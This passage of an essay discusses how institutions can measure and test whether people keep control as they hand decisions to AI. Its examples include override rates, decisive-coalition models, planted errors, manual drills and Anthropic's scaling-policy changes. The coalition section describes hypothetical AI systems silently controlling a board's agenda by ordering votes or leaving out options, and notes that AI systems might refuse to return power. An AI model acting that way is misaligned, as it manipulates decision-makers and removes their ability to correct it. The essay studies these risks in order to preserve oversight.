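The sources have different weaknesses, so using several of them protects the resident better than using a larger number of similar AI models would. She could learn how the town worked in 2019 from an archive, how it works now from a visitor, and how else it could work from a town that kept its clerks.

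If she reads about all of them in one chatbot's summary, though, the same omission could affect everything she learns. Researchers can reduce this risk by putting the most important caveat in the same sentence as the result. If METR's headline finding had been that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, based on evidence the public mostly can't see, a summary would have been less likely to omit the caveat about the evidence. Researchers can also print their findings and send them to libraries and councils, which costs little and gives the resident something to compare with the chatbot's summary.

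## Testing whether human control still works

The town could have a good archive, regular visitors and a neighbor that still employs clerks, and still not know whether its council could refuse a budget. These sources show what people have done or what they believe they could do. Control is an ability, so the most direct way to check it is to use it deliberately before anyone needs it.

Most proposals for monitoring gradual disempowerment track trends rather than test human control directly. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, since people have little control over laws they can't follow. These figures would be fairly cheap to collect, and a series that started now would have a fixed baseline. But the first two measure how much AI does, and people who delegate a lot may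 still be able to take back what they delegated.

### What adoption figures leave out

In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and that many people would welcome the change. He suggests adding other evidence to adoption figures, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job.

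Krueger also considers a formal definition of power from AI theory, roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. He warns that somebody holding a remote control to the universe is not very powerful if the buttons have no labels. People also need to be able to predict what a system will do. An artist who can produce the picture she has in mind has more control than one who prompts an image generator and chooses from the results, which is closer to curating. Similarly, a treasurer who uses AI to work out the effects of her own tax plan has more control than a council that chooses among three finished AI drafts, though an adoption figure would count both as AI use.

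Override rates come closer to measuring control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research institute, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. If people never reject a good recommendation by mistake, then

override rate = share of recommendations that are bad × share of bad ones that people catch

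Suppose 10% of an AI system's recommendations are bad and officials catch 80% of them, so they override 8% of all recommendations. Ten years later they override only 0.8%. The system may have improved so that only 1% of its recommendations are bad, and officials still catch 80% of those. Or 10% may still be bad, and officials now catch only 8% of them. The override rate falls by the same amount in both cases, so it can't show whether officials still catch most bad recommendations.

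### Counting coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measures based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. In that theory, a coalition is decisive for a choice if its members get their way whenever they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left.

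Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. They describe three ways that AI can reduce human agency:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power of their own.
- AI agenda control: AI systems shape which options people get to consider.

On a board of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If two members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. This fall in the minimal coalition size from three to two is disenfranchisement. If AI systems take the empty seats instead, the minimal size stays at three, but the coalitions are no longer all human.

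| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When AI systems hold two of the five seats, people still have a majority, but they can outvote the AI systems only if all three people agree. If the two AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, they need only one person's vote to win. With a third seat, the copies would decide every vote by themselves.

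This is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so an observer has to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions are left. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave a terminal state controlled by AI: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

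### Control without a vote

Agenda control is harder to see. Suppose all five board members are human and have to choose one of three ways to balance the budget.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Raise taxes | Cut road repairs | Close the library |
| Two | Cut road repairs | Close the library | Raise taxes |
| One | Close the library | Raise taxes | Cut road repairs |

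The board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. An AI system has no vote, but it decides the order. If it puts taxes against cutting road repairs first, taxes win 3–2. Closing the library then beats taxes 3–2, although four of the five members would rather cut road repairs than close the library. The system could make either of the other options win by changing the order.

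This trick works only when the members' preferences form a circle and the system knows them. A system that drafts the list of options can more simply leave one out. Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible because people don't know about the options they never see. Anyone who counted only the votes would still find ten minimal coalitions made up entirely of humans.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations track the human membership of decisive coalitions over time, and that policymakers consider a minimum human presence for high-stakes decisions. They also want organizations to benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions.

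The model is useful because it separates changes that a single score for human control would combine. But its users have to specify who is decisive, and formal records don't distinguish five board members who sign whatever the software drafts from five who argue for three evenings. Telling them apart requires observing what happens when the board disagrees with the software, and whether it disagrees when it should.

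### Giving approvers something to reject

Krueger suggests sending human overseers examples that they should flag and seeing whether they do. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command was a test of this kind. The town could do the same with its budget by having an outside accountant put a serious error in the draft, such as a pension payment that appears twice. The accountant would also describe the error in a sealed note to the town's lawyer, so that it never became law.

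One planted error can be more informative than fifteen years of approvals, which were about as likely from a careful council as from a rubber-stamping one. Suppose a careful council would catch the error 80% of the time and a rubber-stamping council 5% of the time. A miss would then be 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 times as likely from the rubber-stamping council. Three misses in a row would be about 107 times as likely, provided the errors were unrelated.

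Showing that reviewers are good takes more tests than showing that they are bad. A clerk who catches 20 planted errors out of 20 might still miss up to 14% of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that she misses fewer than 1%.

Airports have tested their staff like this for years. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Passengers could not have guessed that figure from watching the screeners work every day. Many airports also use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then notifies the screener that it was a test. This may keep screeners alert as well as measure their performance, since it makes targets less rare. If a thousand cases include one real problem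 and a tester plants 20 more, the reviewer has 21 to find instead of one.

The tests have to be written by someone who knows the right answer without asking the AI system. If the system writes the planted errors, it will probably leave out the kinds of error it can't recognize. Reviewers may also learn what a planted error looks like. A commenter under Krueger's post adds that such tests favor failures that are easy to anticipate and miss institutional failures. For example, an overseer may spot a problem but keep quiet for fear of liability, or the organization may respond too slowly.

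Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. A ministry could turn this habit into a gentler test by asking its officials to rank a sample of bids before they see the AI's ranking. If their final rankings always matched the AI's, even when their first ones had not, the ministry would know that they were deferring, but it would still have to find out whether they were right to defer.

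### A day without the AI system

Catching an error is easier than doing the work, so the ministry also needs to know whether its staff could manage without the system. It could switch the system off for a day and have officials judge the bids themselves. *Who's in Charge?* warns that human-AI teams could outcompete people working alone, while the values expressed in the teams' output drift away from those people would express on their own. To check for this, the ministry could compare the officials' choices with the AI's on the same bids. If the AI consistently preferred cheaper suppliers and the officials preferred more reliable ones, the minister could decide which she wanted.

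The best evidence that practice preserves such abilities comes from aviation, where autopilots have done much of the flying for decades. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent flying predicted the pilots' performance better than total experience did. The researchers did not randomly assign pilots to different amounts of practice, so part of the difference may have other causes. But the result fits the usual experience of musicians and athletes. The US Federal Aviation Administration had already asked airlines in 2013 to encourage more flying by hand, after it found an increase in handling errors.

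Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hands-on flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. If officials are similar, the ministry would learn little from a drill in which they fill in the forms by hand, and would need one in which they decide which supplier to trust.

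Power companies test parts of their blackout recovery plans, since they can't black out a country for practice. North American reliability standards require tests at least every three years of the generators that can start without outside electricity and would restart the grid after a total blackout. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them.

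A one-day drill can give false comfort, because people can postpone difficult work until the system comes back. Suppose the ministry judges 200 bids a day with AI and its officials can judge 30 without it. One day leaves a backlog of 170 bids, which the system may clear overnight. A month of twenty working days would leave 3,400, delaying roads and hospitals. The ministry should therefore record how much work its staff finished, as well as whether the drill passed without a disaster.

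Drills in one organization may also not be enough to keep a skill alive. MIT summarizes a theoretical model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which people stop trying to learn because AI gives them good answers, and society's shared knowledge erodes. The model has a tipping point, and a community needs to keep enough people learning to stay above it. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but when AI is very accurate, the loss of knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model is not evidence about drills, but it suggests the need for them could grow as AI gets better.

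### Taking a decision back

A day without AI shows whether people can cope for a short time. To find out whether a handover could be reversed, a ministry has to take a decision back from the AI for several months and record how long officials need before they make it about as well as they did before delegating it.

How long people take matters as much as the result. Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control must be able to set and reset goals, and must have enough capacity, including time to react, to deal with whatever gets in the way. Suppose the town's AI system delivers its draft budget on May 1 and the law requires a budget by June 30, which leaves 60 days to replace the draft. The council's veto works if people could write a different budget in 45 days, but if they would need 90, the council could reject the draft without being able to replace it in time. The town might never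 notice when the time needed passed 60 days unless somebody measured it every few years.

The US Naval Academy reversed a small handover of this kind in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars. It had stopped in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was so much better, and it resumed partly over fears that an enemy could attack the satellites. The gap was short enough that plenty of officers still knew the method, and merchant marine cadets had gone on learning it, whereas after sixty years the academy would have had to start from books.

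A large organization can't test everything. Suppose 10 of the ministry's 200 handovers have become irreversible and the ministry tests five a year, chosen at random. It has a 23% chance of finding at least one of the ten in the first year. If it never repeats a test, its chance of finding one within ten years is about 95%, but by then more handovers will probably have become irreversible. The ministry would do better to start with decisions whose last human expert is about to retire.

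Reversal drills are expensive and can do harm. If officials choose worse suppliers than the AI system would have, taxpayers pay the difference, and worse decisions in a hospital would hurt patients. Organizations can avoid this by running some drills on old cases or alongside the live system. But the decisions made in those drills don't take effect, so the drills are weaker evidence of whether the organization could really take back control.

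### Drills that nobody can fail

An organization that has to hold a drill every year will be tempted to make it easy. It may announce the date in advance, choose a quiet week and bring back the same retired expert each time. Passing such a drill shows little more than that the expert is still available and willing to help.

Even serious training can become too familiar. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but less appropriately and much less consistently when they came unexpectedly, apparently because the pilots had learned to pass the test. A town that held its budget drill every March with the same accounts would probably have the same problem, and could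 reduce it by letting an outsider choose the date and the task.

People can also run an honest drill and then fail to act on the result. In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Many of its recommendations were still unfinished when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the government did not publish the report until months later, in October 2020. The exercise had identified the weaknesses, but it did not oblige anyone to fix them, and ministers wanted to spend the money on other things.

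### Limits written down in advance

The town could decide before the drill what it would do about a bad result. For example, if people needed more than 60 days to write a budget without the AI system, the council would hand over no more work to the system until they could meet that limit. A written limit also gives somebody in the self-torturer's position a place to stop. People can still change the limit, but they have to rewrite it, and others can compare the two versions.

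Anthropic set limits like this for its AI models in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy named dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, it dropped that commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

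Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without help from governments.

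Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old rules had distorted the company's judgment. People had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so might mean stopping for years. He also thought a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm. He thought people should judge each revision on its merits and not treat every loosening as dishonorable.

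Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and critics thought this showed that its promises meant little. Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Without a clear line, the company could keep finding reasons to accept a little more risk. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that an honest statement of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. However, they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

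The old limit was never as firm as it looked, because the 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund found the exception in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitment was stricter.

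Version 3.0 also dropped the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI that does AI research. That threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy keeps only the higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Someone who read only the new policy would not know that the lower threshold had existed.

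Barkett and colleagues test for normalization by asking whether revisions follow safety information or competition. Anthropic cites both here: ambiguous biology results, which are new information about safety, and worry about rivals, which is a competitive reason. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, so the Pentagon pressure that Engadget linked to it can at most have affected the timing. The test doesn't show whether this revision is normalization, but outsiders could apply it only because the old limits were in writing.

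Frequent small changes are harder to follow. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but listed none for version 3.0. To see the total change, a reader would have to compare the latest version with the 2023 version.

The town can learn from Anthropic's difficulties. It should choose a limit that a drill can measure clearly, such as a number of days, and decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. Nobody who would lose money if the town failed the drill should score it. The town must also be able to bear the penalty. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025 when it could not rule out the biological risk, but those safeguards cost far less than a pause. After a bad result, the town would be more likely to follow a rule that stopped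 further handovers than one that switched off the budget system in June.

It also matters who can change the limit. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company could still slow down without a rule requiring it, but no threshold had triggered the delay, and Anthropic alone decided how long it would last. In the same essay, Amodei called for regulation that would block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. A company could not change such a law by itself. The town could likewise put its 60-day limit in a bylaw, so that the council would have to vote in public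 to raise it to 90.
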